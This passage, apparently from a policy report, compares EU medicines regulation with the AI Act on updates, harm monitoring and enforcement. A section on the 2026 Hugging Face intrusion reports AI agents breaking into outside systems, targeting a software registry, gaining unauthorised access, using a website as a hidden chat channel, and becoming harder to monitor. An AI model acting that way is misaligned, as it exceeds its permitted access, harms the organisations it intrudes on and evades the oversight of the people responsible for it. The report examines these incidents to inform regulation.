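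The more important weakness is that the provider usually judges its own plan. For hiring, credit and the other areas where self-assessment is the only procedure, the provider writes the plan, decides whether it is good enough, and later decides whether an update falls within it. Biometric systems with a notified body's certificate get more scrutiny, because their providers must tell the body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to extend the certificate or start the assessment again. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, these certificates also expire after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, while self-assessed systems have no expiry date.

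The Act's exemption for systems already on sale also gives some providers a reason to avoid improving their products, because a significant design change ends the exemption. A provider with a mediocre tool may make small patches instead of redesigning it, or describe a redesign as a patch.

### When the model underneath changes

A small firm's hiring tool often runs on another company's general-purpose model, accessed over the internet. That company can change or retire the model without asking the small firm. The definition of substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change, so the small firm may have to repeat its conformity assessment because of the other company's decision.

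The new model may be better in general but worse at the task that matters. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave an early example in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart under the same name. Accuracy on one set of questions about whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The questions were artificial, but a firm that used the model for something similar would have seen an unexpected drop in accuracy.

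Providers can protect themselves from unannounced changes by requesting a dated version of the model instead of "the latest". They can also run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where it changes only if they change it. But they are then responsible for hosting and security, which a ten-person firm may do badly.

The retirement of a model is harder to avoid. The AI Act requires model developers to keep the information they give other companies up to date, but it sets no minimum notice for withdrawing a model. Anthropic's published policy, for example, has been to give at least 60 days' notice. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool can probably test a replacement model in that time. If a public regulator had to approve the replacement, 60 days would be too short even for the equivalent of a major variation with one round of questions. If the EU required approval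 for such changes, it would therefore also need to require longer notice, perhaps a year, before developers withdraw models that high-risk systems depend on.

Some companies have a slightly similar relationship under medicines law. When the maker of an original drug changes its safety information, the makers of generic copies must apply within two months to make the same change. Their task is easier than an AI provider's because the EMA publishes the approved wording for them to copy, while nobody publishes a list of the ways a new model will rank nurses differently.

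### Agents that learn or gain tools

AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, can change without anyone releasing a new version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes recruitment agents that screen and rank CVs, book interviews through a calendar, write rejection emails and conduct a first interview by chat. Such an agent may keep notes on which applicants a recruiter liked. After a few months, copies of the same agent at 200 employers could rank applicants in 200 different ways, some reflecting a recruiter's prejudices.

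Whether Article 43(4) exempts this kind of learning depends on how precisely the provider has described it. "The agent will adapt to each recruiter's preferences" hardly describes a predetermined change. A provider could instead let the agent remember how a recruiter likes to schedule interviews but stop it from using its notes to rank applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. As of early 2026, the AI Office had issued no guidance on agents that would confirm or soften this conclusion.

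New tools raise a different problem, because the employer may add them rather than the provider. If an employer connects its recruitment agent to a web search, the agent can find applicants' photographs, political posts and health fundraisers. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so the employer could become legally responsible for the whole system by changing a setting.

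The article recommends that providers start by listing every external action the agent can take, every system it connects to, and everyone it affects. A regulator could treat that list like a medicine's authorised uses. The agent could learn and adapt within the list, but adding a tool outside it would need approval. The provider would have to build the software so that customers could not add unapproved tools.

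Even a fixed list would not make an agent predictable. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after it goes on sale. The paper describes experiments in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. In Anthropic's own offices, the second version did much better than the first. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. The customers had changed but the agent had not been updated, so a regulator that looked only at version numbers would have missed the drop in performance.

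### How fast AI really changes

The EMA's procedures look far too slow for the pace of model releases. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis counted four Google DeepMind models in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. At that rate, Google DeepMind would release about 15 models during the 180 active days of a standard EMA assessment under the new medicines law, and about five during the 60 days for a major variation.

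This comparison overstates the problem. The four were separate models, not four updates of one high-risk system. The provider of a hiring tool picks a model, tests it and may keep it for a year or more while dozens of others are released and withdrawn. A new model concerns the regulator only when somebody puts it into a high-risk system.

The best data on how often regulated AI systems change come from American medical devices. In *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), Kevin Wu and colleagues examined the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed on the market. Makers reported retraining fewer than 2% of these devices on new data, and reported new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. These figures leave out changes too small to need a new submission to the FDA. They may also reflect the effect of regulation, because companies that have to seek permission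 for retraining will do less of it.

Keeping a model frozen also has drawbacks. Wu and colleagues also tested models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, performance fell by as much as 0.18 when they tried a model at new hospitals. Retraining on the new hospitals' images largely solved this, but it made the model worse at its original hospital. An update can therefore help some patients and harm others, and an average over all patients may hide the harm.

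Comparable figures do not seem to exist for hiring tools or credit scorers. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to them yet, and will not require anyone to report ordinary updates publicly when they do. A regulator could fill this gap cheaply by requiring providers to keep a public log of changes and their dates, well before it decides which changes need approval.

### What the EMA did with an AI tool

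The EMA has already had to decide how an AI system may change. In February 2025 the CHMP adopted its first favourable opinion on an AI tool for drug trials, AIM-NASH, from the American company PathAI. The tool examines images of liver tissue and scores how badly the disease MASH has damaged the liver, and a specialist then accepts or rejects its scores. According to the EMA, PathAI trained it on more than 100,000 annotations that 59 pathologists made on over 5,000 biopsies.

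The opinion means that the EMA will accept AIM-NASH's measurements as evidence when a company applies to sell a new liver drug, but it does not authorise the tool as a product. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports that the tool was at least as accurate as individual pathologists at measuring scarring and fat, and better at measuring inflammation and swollen cells, on which pathologists disagree most.

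However, the opinion applies only to the "locked" version that the EMA assessed. PathAI cannot retrain it on a significant amount of new data without producing new evidence, and a major change may require a new qualification. The opinion also specifies the model of scanner that makes the images. The EMA "highly encouraged" PathAI to improve the tool, but it does not yet have a procedure for approving improvements. The opinion gives a "Qualification Variation" as an example of such a procedure.

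Small changes may cause the most repetitive work. Every drug company that relies on a slightly altered AIM-NASH has to document the change in its own application, so if five companies use the tool, the EMA may receive five explanations of the same change. Shared assessments are meant to prevent this kind of duplication for medicines.

Locking a tool of this kind makes sense because a change halfway through a trial could make patients appear to get better when the tool had only become more lenient. A hiring tool has less need for such consistency. Getting approval for the locked version was also slow. PathAI sent the EMA a first draft of its plans in October 2020 and received advice in November 2021. It submitted the finished work in June 2023, and the favourable opinion came 20 months later. This matters for proposals to use the EMA as a model for regulating AI, because the agency handled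 an AI tool by approving one version and deferring later changes.

### One hiring tool, three updates

A regulator could handle updates in four ways: approve each version, approve a plan of permitted changes, approve the developer's quality system, or let the developer go ahead and monitor the results. An invented hiring tool shows how they differ. Its provider makes three updates in a year:

- in spring, it retrains the tool on the past year's applications;
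- in summer, it switches to a new general-purpose model because the supplier is retiring the old one;
- in autumn, it adds a chat interviewer that can reject applicants without a recruiter's approval.

The provider has a test set of 2,000 applicants whom experienced recruiters considered strong, half of them under 50. The table shows how many each version shortlists.

| Version | Under 50 (of 1,000) | 50 or over (of 1,000) | Gap | All strong applicants |
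|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 780 | 2 points | 79% |
| After retraining | 820 | 770 | 5 points | 79.5% |
| After the model switch | 840 | 760 | 8 points | 80% |
| With the interviewer | 860 | 750 | 11 points | 80.5% |

Each of the three updates makes the tool slightly better overall but slightly worse for older applicants. A provider that tracks only overall performance, shown in the last column, will see only improvements.

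Under **version-by-version approval**, the regulator would assess every update before release. At the pace of a major variation with one round of questions, the three assessments would take 12 to 15 months, so the provider could not keep to its schedule. The provider might also lose the old model before it was allowed to use the new one. Applicants would face known faults in the meantime.

The regulator could still miss the age gap. Drug companies must present a variation as a comparison of the current and proposed versions, and an assessor who compared each hiring tool only with its predecessor would see a difference of just three points each time. The EMA also makes companies discuss the overall balance of benefits and risks, and an AI regulator would similarly need to look back to the original. A regulator that reviewed only new versions would also miss changes that happen between them,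 such as the growth of an agent's memory. It could detect these by running the same CVs through the live tool at irregular intervals and comparing the rankings with the ones it approved.

The FDA can approve planned changes to AI medical devices in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and it issued final guidance in December 2024. A company can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

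Under such a plan, the retraining could go ahead within days of passing its tests. The model switch could too, if the plan covered replacement models, though a sensible regulator might require more tests. The interviewer would need a new assessment because it does a different job and removes the recruiter from some decisions.

The result depends on how the plan defines success. The retraining and the model switch both pass if the plan lets the age gap grow by up to four points per update, but the model switch fails if the plan caps the gap at six points. In its guidance, the FDA deals with part of this problem by asking companies to consider the combined effect of their planned changes, but a fixed limit is easier to enforce.

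An updated model can still cause harm that the plan does not test for. It might be worse at reading CVs from people who write in their second language, while the plan tests only for differences by age and sex. Providers can also tune a tool to pass a familiar test. The regulator would notice either problem more easily if it kept its own test set secret from the provider and occasionally added new groups of applicants.

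The regulator would assess and approve the provider's quality system, which covers how it develops, tests and releases software, and then trust the provider to make individual updates. The FDA tested a similar approach from 2017 in a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a programme properly. In the EU, notified bodies already assess the quality systems of medical device companies, and the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have procedures for managing changes.

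This is fast and suits companies that update often. But if the provider's procedures only required overall accuracy to rise, all three updates could go out with their paperwork in order. To find the age gap, an inspector would have to pick a recent update without warning, repeat the tests, and break the results down by age. The breast implant maker PIP also had a certified quality system, so inspectors need to examine products as well as procedures.

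If the regulator relied on monitoring, the provider would release all three updates at once, and either the provider or the regulator would look for harm afterwards. Suppose the tool screens 10,000 strong applicants aged 50 or over each month. The original version would have shortlisted 7,800 of them, but the final version shortlists 7,500. If it takes six months to discover this, the tool will have rejected 1,800 more of these applicants than the original would have.

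It could well take that long. With 1,000 people in each group, the age gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a five-point gap after the retraining might not be a real change from the original two. An 11-point gap would be obvious, but only to someone who knew the applicants' ages and had interviewed a random sample of those the tool rejected. Incident reports would help little, because rejected applicants seldom know what the tool did.

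Monitoring measures what happens to real applicants, so it can find problems at a single employer or after the model's supplier makes an unannounced change. None of the three forms of approval can do this well.

### A rule for AI updates

Approving a plan for future changes looks like the best way to handle updates to high-risk AI, with monitoring to catch what the plan misses. The plan lets the provider make routine updates quickly and commits it to tests beforehand. Article 43(4) of the AI Act already contains this idea, but someone independent of the provider needs to check the plan.

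The EU could require this without rewriting the Act. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend the outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other self-assessed areas. It can apply the whole procedure "or parts thereof", so it could leave the first assessment with the provider and send only the change plan to a notified body. The Commission must consider whether self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Reviewing plans would take far less capacity than reviewing every system, although a plan is hard to judge without knowing something about the system it covers.

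Updates outside the plan should fall into classes, as variations to a medicine's authorisation do. Providers could release corrections that do not affect rankings first and list them afterwards in a yearly report. Unclassified updates could wait 30 days before release, and new functions such as the chat interviewer would need a full assessment. Providers would naturally describe their updates as minor, so the classes should depend on measured effects as far as possible.

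EU banking law is a better precedent for handling such changes than medicines law. Many banks use their own statistical models to calculate how risky their loans are, and the result determines how much capital they must hold. Under rules adopted in 2014, a bank needs its supervisor's permission for a model change that lowers its calculated risk by at least 1.5% overall, or by at least 15% for the loans that the model covers. For many smaller changes, it only has to notify the supervisor. A regulator of AI hiring systems could set a similar threshold for changes in the gap between groups of applicants, measured against the version it first assessed.

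The regulator could adopt the EMA's shared assessment for new general-purpose models. If 40 hiring tools depend on a model that its developer is about to retire, one team could test the replacement on common hiring tasks and publish the results. Each provider would still have to test its own tool, because instructions and settings differ, but 40 small firms would not have to find the same fault separately.

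Urgent fixes need a separate route. If a provider finds that its tool is rejecting everyone with a foreign degree, it should correct the fault or switch off the function that day, and send the regulator its evidence within 15 days, as drug companies do. The regulator would have to check that the emergency was real, since impatient providers would otherwise claim emergencies to avoid waiting for approval.

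## Finding harm in use and acting on it

The main trial of Kisunla had 1,736 patients, about half of whom took the drug. A trial of that size will almost certainly miss a side effect that affects one user in 50,000. Drug regulators therefore keep looking for harm after a medicine goes on sale, and the EU has a large shared system for this. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for harm, but its reporting rules depend on somebody noticing the harm, and the people affected often cannot notice it.

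### From one patient to a new warning

Suppose a woman in Lisbon develops liver failure a month after starting a new medicine. Her doctor suspects the drug and reports the case to the Portuguese medicines agency or to the company. She can also report it herself. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the liver failure, because the system collects reports of suspected side effects.

The agency or company must then send the case to EudraVigilance, the EU's shared database of suspected side effects, which the EMA runs. The deadline is 15 days if the reaction is serious and 90 days if not. Companies must also send in serious cases from outside the EU. EudraVigilance received about 3.5 million reports in 2021, nearly twice as many as in 2020, mostly because of the Covid-19 vaccines.

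Nobody could spot patterns by reading that many reports, so the EMA and the national agencies compare proportions. Say that 40 of the 2,000 reports about the Lisbon patient's drug mention liver failure, which is 2%, against 0.5% of the reports about all other medicines. The odds that a report mentions liver failure are then about four times as high for this drug:

(40 ÷ 1,960) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 99.5) ≈ 4.1

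Regulators call a result like this a potential signal. The drug may not be the cause; for example, doctors may mostly prescribe it to people whose livers are already damaged. EMA staff look for signals about centrally authorised medicines, and the member states divide the other substances among themselves. If a first check doesn't rule out a signal, it goes to PRAC, the EMA's safety committee.

PRAC can ask the company for more data, call for a study or immediately recommend a change. Often it recommends a new warning in the leaflet, which the company adds through a variation. If the problem may be serious enough to justify restricting or withdrawing the medicine, PRAC carries out a full review, the CHMP gives an opinion, and the European Commission takes a decision that binds every member state.

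The first step is the weakest, because most doctors and patients never report anything. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. EudraVigilance therefore cannot show how common a side effect is. It can still show that a side effect is reported unusually often for one drug, as long as doctors under-report side effects to a similar degree for most drugs. A frightening news story can distort this comparison by prompting people to report a particular reaction to a particular drug.

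The EMA also has ways of finding harm that do not depend on someone suspecting a drug. Companies submit regular safety reports, usually every six months for the first two years on the market, and may have to run safety studies. Since 2022 the EMA has been building DARWIN EU, a network for studying the health records of well over 100 million patients. Researchers can use it to compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not, even if no doctor has linked the drug to an illness.

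### Reporting a serious AI incident

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. The provider must follow a monitoring plan, which forms part of its technical documentation. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for these plans, but under the European Union's 2026 amendments it will instead issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of Annex III systems three months before the high-risk rules apply to them.

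Article 73 covers serious incidents. The provider must report one as soon as it finds a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits:

| Serious incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
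| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If an employer or another deployer discovers the problem, it must tell the provider first and then the authority. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must inform the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also alerts the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. The provider must investigate, but it has to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

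For systems under the AI Office's supervision, the new Article 75(1a) instead requires the provider to report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a model developer with its European base in Dublin sells a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants in Poland, the AI Office sends the report to the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require anyone to send it to Poland's market surveillance authority. Drug regulators avoid this problem because every national agency can search EudraVigilance.

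The AI Act has no equivalent of that database. Its public register of high-risk systems does not list incidents. A person who thinks an AI system has harmed them can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but nobody has to combine that complaint with similar ones from other countries.

The reporting threshold is also higher for AI than for medicines. A provider that reports discrimination as a serious incident is saying that its product led somebody to break the law, while a doctor can report liver failure without accusing anyone. Many providers will conclude that their evidence is not quite strong enough to report. Requiring them to report *suspected* breaches, and guaranteeing that a report is not an admission of fault, would bring the AI rules closer to those for medicines.

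### Harm that shows only in group figures

Few rejected job applicants now know that software ranked their CV. From December 2027, employers will have to tell applicants if a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but an explanation of one rejection will seldom reveal discrimination.

If a tool shortlists 40% of male applicants and 34% of equally qualified women, it rejects 66 out of 100 women, six more than if it treated them like the men. Bias therefore causes six of the 66 rejections, or one in eleven. None of the 66 women can tell whether she is one of the six, and each could receive a plausible explanation for her rejection.

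The employer may not notice either. If 100 men and 100 women apply, the six-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Across 200 employers of that size, the margin falls to just under one point and the bias is obvious. The best argument for copying EudraVigilance is that pooled data can reveal a harm that nobody could find in one employer's data.

Missed harms are also a problem for "AI-vigilance", Fabian Lütz's adaptation of drug-safety monitoring, if it relies mainly on reports. Reports would work for some AI harms. A man arrested after a false face match knows that something went wrong, and his lawyer can report it. But Lütz's main concern is discrimination, which victims can rarely recognise. Doctors miss most side effects in their own patients, so rejected applicants will probably miss nearly all of the bias against them. AI-vigilance would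 need to work more like DARWIN EU, regularly comparing groups whether or not anyone has complained.

AI is easier to monitor than medicines in one respect, because software can log every output, while a pill leaves no record of what it did. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum may be long enough to study hiring, but it is too short for credit, because lenders need years to learn which borrowers repay.

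The logs are useful for finding discrimination only if somebody also knows which group each applicant belongs to. Article 4a of the Act lets both deployers and providers use sensitive data to look for bias. One condition is that no other party may access the data, so 200 employers could not pool data on their applicants' ethnicity under this article. They could instead send the provider or the regulator the number of applicants and the number shortlisted in each group. The calculation above needs only these totals, although they do not show whether the groups were equally qualified. The regulator could investigate a suspicious gap by interviewing rejected applicants.

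Equality bodies could help with this. They can obtain a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority and, if the documents do not settle the matter, ask the authority to organise tests of the system. The Commission is also preparing a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must complete before using a high-risk system and then send to the authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The template would be a good place to request yearly totals, but most private employers do not have to do this assessment, so the regulator would need a separate rule for hiring tools.

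### The Hugging Face intrusion

The EU's first real experience of AI incident reporting has come from general-purpose models, which have separate rules. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Their code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model was responsible. A week later OpenAI said that models it had been testing had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

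Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post (Gao Ya, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office, so the complaint is fair only if the notification came after the post.

The incidents that OpenAI did not formally report are more troubling. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. It also filed no report when its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift chat forum. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, and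 Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting this duty narrowly.

Drug companies have less discretion than AI developers over what to report. Medicines law defines a serious reaction by its consequences, such as death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Companies must also report milder reactions in the EU, within 90 days. AI developers could likewise report serious incidents within days and list lesser ones every quarter. The AI Office could then notice a series of small escapes before a large one.

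It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models still being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this doubt about the Hugging Face case. The legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) traces it to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that at least one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so this exclusion would be a weak defence for OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

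Medicines law closed the same gap long ago. If a volunteer in a drug trial has an unexpected serious reaction that the drug may have caused, the company running the trial has to report it to EudraVigilance within 15 days, or seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. The AI Act has a similar rule for providers' tests of high-risk systems in real conditions, but not for tests meant to stay in the laboratory.

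The Commission's follow-up has been slow but persistent. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Anthropic was sent a request because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting.

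In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

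More than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the regulator was still asking how many incidents there had been. An EMA for AI would face the same difficulty without its own source of data, because DIGITAL SME is right that almost everything the public knows about the intrusion comes from the company responsible.

This case was easy to detect. The victim was a technology company that found the intruder itself and had records of the intruder's actions. The intrusion also made headlines and has an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)). A monitor based on news stories will catch escaped agents, but it will probably miss a hiring tool that shortlists six fewer women in every hundred.

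### Who can stop a product

Once a regulator has found harm, it needs the power to act. The table compares a centrally authorised medicine with the two kinds of high-risk AI system.

| Power | Medicine | AI system under a national authority | AI system under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the company | National agencies | National authority | AI Office, with national help |
| Stop the product in one country in an emergency | That country | That country's authority | AI Office |
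| Decide for the whole EU | Commission, after an EMA opinion | Commission, if there is an objection | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 5% of EU turnover | Usually €15 million or 3% of world turnover | Usually €15 million or 3% of world turnover |

In an emergency, any member state can suspend the use of a centrally authorised medicine on its territory. It must give the Commission and the EMA its reasons by the next working day, which starts an EU-wide review. The suspension can last until the Commission takes a final decision.

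The Commission can also fine a company that neglects its safety duties, though this power is almost untested. In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche had left about 80,000 reports from an American patient programme unchecked for side effects, and some 15,000 of the reports mentioned deaths. The EMA investigated and found no change in the balance of benefits and risks of the medicines involved. The Commission closed the case in 2017 without a fine.

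For most high-risk AI systems, the national authority acts first. If it finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it can order the company to correct or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and it then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If somebody objects, the EU safeguard procedure begins, and the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the restriction or ban was justified.

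The AI Office has stronger tools for the systems it supervises, most of them in Articles 75a to 75c. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms, and order the company to explain its system and keep its data. The Office can fine companies and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they comply. A company can end an investigation by offering commitments, which the Office can make binding. The Office has to notify a member state's authority before it restricts a system in that country.

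The AI Office may use the information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act, and this limit looks unwise. According to Recital 32, evidence can pass between AI Act cases and Digital Services Act cases only if the company agrees. If AI Office inspectors found that a platform's chatbot was harming children, their colleagues who enforce the Digital Services Act would need the platform's permission to use the evidence.

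The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A Commission spokesman mentioned recalls in September after the incidents with OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

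The biggest difference from medicines (second row of the table) is that a national authority cannot suspend an AI system under the AI Office's supervision by acting against its provider. It can send the Office a reasoned request, but the four-month limit applies only to the reply, not to any investigation that follows. The request must also go through the country's official contact point for AI, and only eight member states had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to Gao.

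### March 2021

AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, which the EU authorised in January 2021, is the best-known case in which member states and the EMA acted differently.

| Date in 2021 | National governments | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria stops using one batch after a death | |
| 11 March | Denmark pauses all use, and Norway and Iceland follow | Says that the benefits still outweigh the risks |
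| 15 March | Germany, France, Italy and Spain pause | Repeats its view |
| 18 March | | PRAC confirms the balance is positive but finds a possible link to very rare clots |
| 19 March | Germany, France and Italy resume | |
| 7 April | | PRAC lists the clots as a very rare side effect |
| 14 April | Denmark drops the vaccine for good | |

The two sides were answering different questions. The EMA looked at blood clots in general and found no more than expected in a population of that size. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German agency responsible for vaccines, looked at a rare clot in the veins of the brain and found seven cases among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when about one would have been normal. The Germans had found a real side effect, but the EMA was also right that the vaccine prevented far more deaths than it caused, since the clots affected roughly one person in 100,000 while Covid-19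 was killing more than 2,000 people a day in the EU.

National governments ran the vaccination campaigns, so most could stop giving the vaccine without using the emergency power in medicines law. For the same reason, the EMA could not make them resume. Most countries resumed because PRAC had examined their concern and published its conclusion within a week. Several then limited the vaccine to older people, for whom Covid-19 was more dangerous and the clots seemed rarer, although the EU authorisation had no such limit.

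The pauses made people miss appointments and hurt the vaccine's reputation, which never recovered. A YouGov poll that month found that 61% of French people and 55% of Germans thought the vaccine unsafe. News of the deaths would have caused some of that fear anyway, so nobody can say how much the pauses added. But the pauses also put pressure on the EMA to investigate the specific clots quickly, which a system with a single central decision-maker might not have done.

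### The same dispute over an AI service

Suppose the Danish market surveillance authority finds evidence that a hiring tool unfairly rejects women. The AI Office supervises the tool because its provider also developed the underlying model. If Denmark wrote to the Office, the Office could take four months to say whether it would act. When Denmark paused use of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021, the EMA took 27 days to add blood clots to the vaccine's list of side effects.

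The AI Office could move faster, because market surveillance law lets authorities skip the usual hearing period of at least ten working days when a decision is urgent. But if the office doubted the Danish evidence, it would have no reason to hurry, and Danish applicants would keep facing the tool until it decided.

Denmark would have one way round this, because it still supervises the employers that use the tool. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The Danish authority could give every employer that uses the tool such a reason by sending them its findings. Governments did something similar in 2021, when they stopped using the vaccine without changing its authorisation. The provider would probably object that Denmark was evading the AI Office's exclusive competence, and nobody has yet tested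 the point in court.

If the tool came from a small firm without its own model, and the firm refused to fix it, Denmark could ban it nationally. If another country objected, employers in Copenhagen might be unable to use the tool for six months while employers across the border in Malmö carried on. This inconsistency would be less harmful than the vaccine dispute, because recruiters can do without the tool for six months, but people could not put off their risk of catching Covid-19. Before any ban, a regulator should have to weigh the harm of stopping a system as well as the harm of leaving it in use.

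Software also differs from vaccines in that one country's action can change a service for everyone, because a provider may prefer to run a single version. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The other EU authorities left it available and set up a task force. OpenAI returned to Italy with clearer privacy information and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data for training. The Italian order was disruptive, but it got results much sooner than the task force did.

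Data protection law also has a better emergency rule than the AI Act. Under Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an authority that is not leading the case can still take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent decision, due within two weeks. Norway used this rule in July 2023 to ban Meta's behavioural advertising, which targets adverts by tracking what people do online. In October the Board told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

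The EU should add a similar power to Article 75 of the AI Act. A national authority could suspend an AI system on its territory for 30 days if it had evidence of serious harm, and would send that evidence to the AI Office by the next working day. The Office would have two weeks to publish a first assessment, and only the Office could extend the suspension. PRAC took less time in March 2021, but it already had the case reports in a shared database when Denmark raised the alarm, whereas the AI Office would first have to ask the provider for its logs.

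## Staffing and paying for the work

The EMA has about a thousand staff, but experts at national agencies do much of the scientific work, and drug companies pay for nearly all of it through fees. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement only if national authorities had experts to lend, and most member states have been slow even to name those authorities.

### How the EMA pays for assessments

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Administrative aspects*, the agency had 1,035 staff in December 2025 and revenue of €607.56 million that year. It paid €234.67 million of this to national medicines agencies, a third more than in 2024. The increase follows a new fee law, Regulation (EU) 2024/568, which has applied since January 2025 and ties the fees and the payments to estimated costs.

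The European Medicines Agency's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) shows how the money moves:

1. The company pays the EMA a fee when it applies. In 2025 this averaged about €720,000 for a medicine with a new active substance and €180,000 for a generic, after discounts.
2. The EMA pays the agencies that supply the rapporteur and co-rapporteur. The rate for a given task is the same in every country.
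3. Once the medicine is authorised, the company pays an annual fee. The EMA shares this with the national agencies too, because their assessors keep monitoring the medicine.

Small companies and developers of medicines for rare diseases pay less or nothing for many services. These and other reductions came to €88 million in 2025.

The European Medicines Agency gets most of its revenue from fees and little from taxpayers. Its *Budget 2026* (2025) forecasts total revenue of €615.5 million, including €563.2 million from fees and €46.3 million from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area. Annual fees on human medicines should bring in €271 million, compared with €200 million from applications and other services for these medicines.

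The national agencies also earn most of their EMA income from work other than assessing new human medicines. Those assessments earned them €45 million in 2025, 19% of the total. Their share of the annual fees was €85 million, and the rest came mainly from scientific advice, variations, safety reports and inspections. An AI regulator that budgeted only for first assessments would have far too little money.

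### A few countries do much of the work

The payments are a rough guide to how much each country does.

| Country | EMA payments in 2025 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
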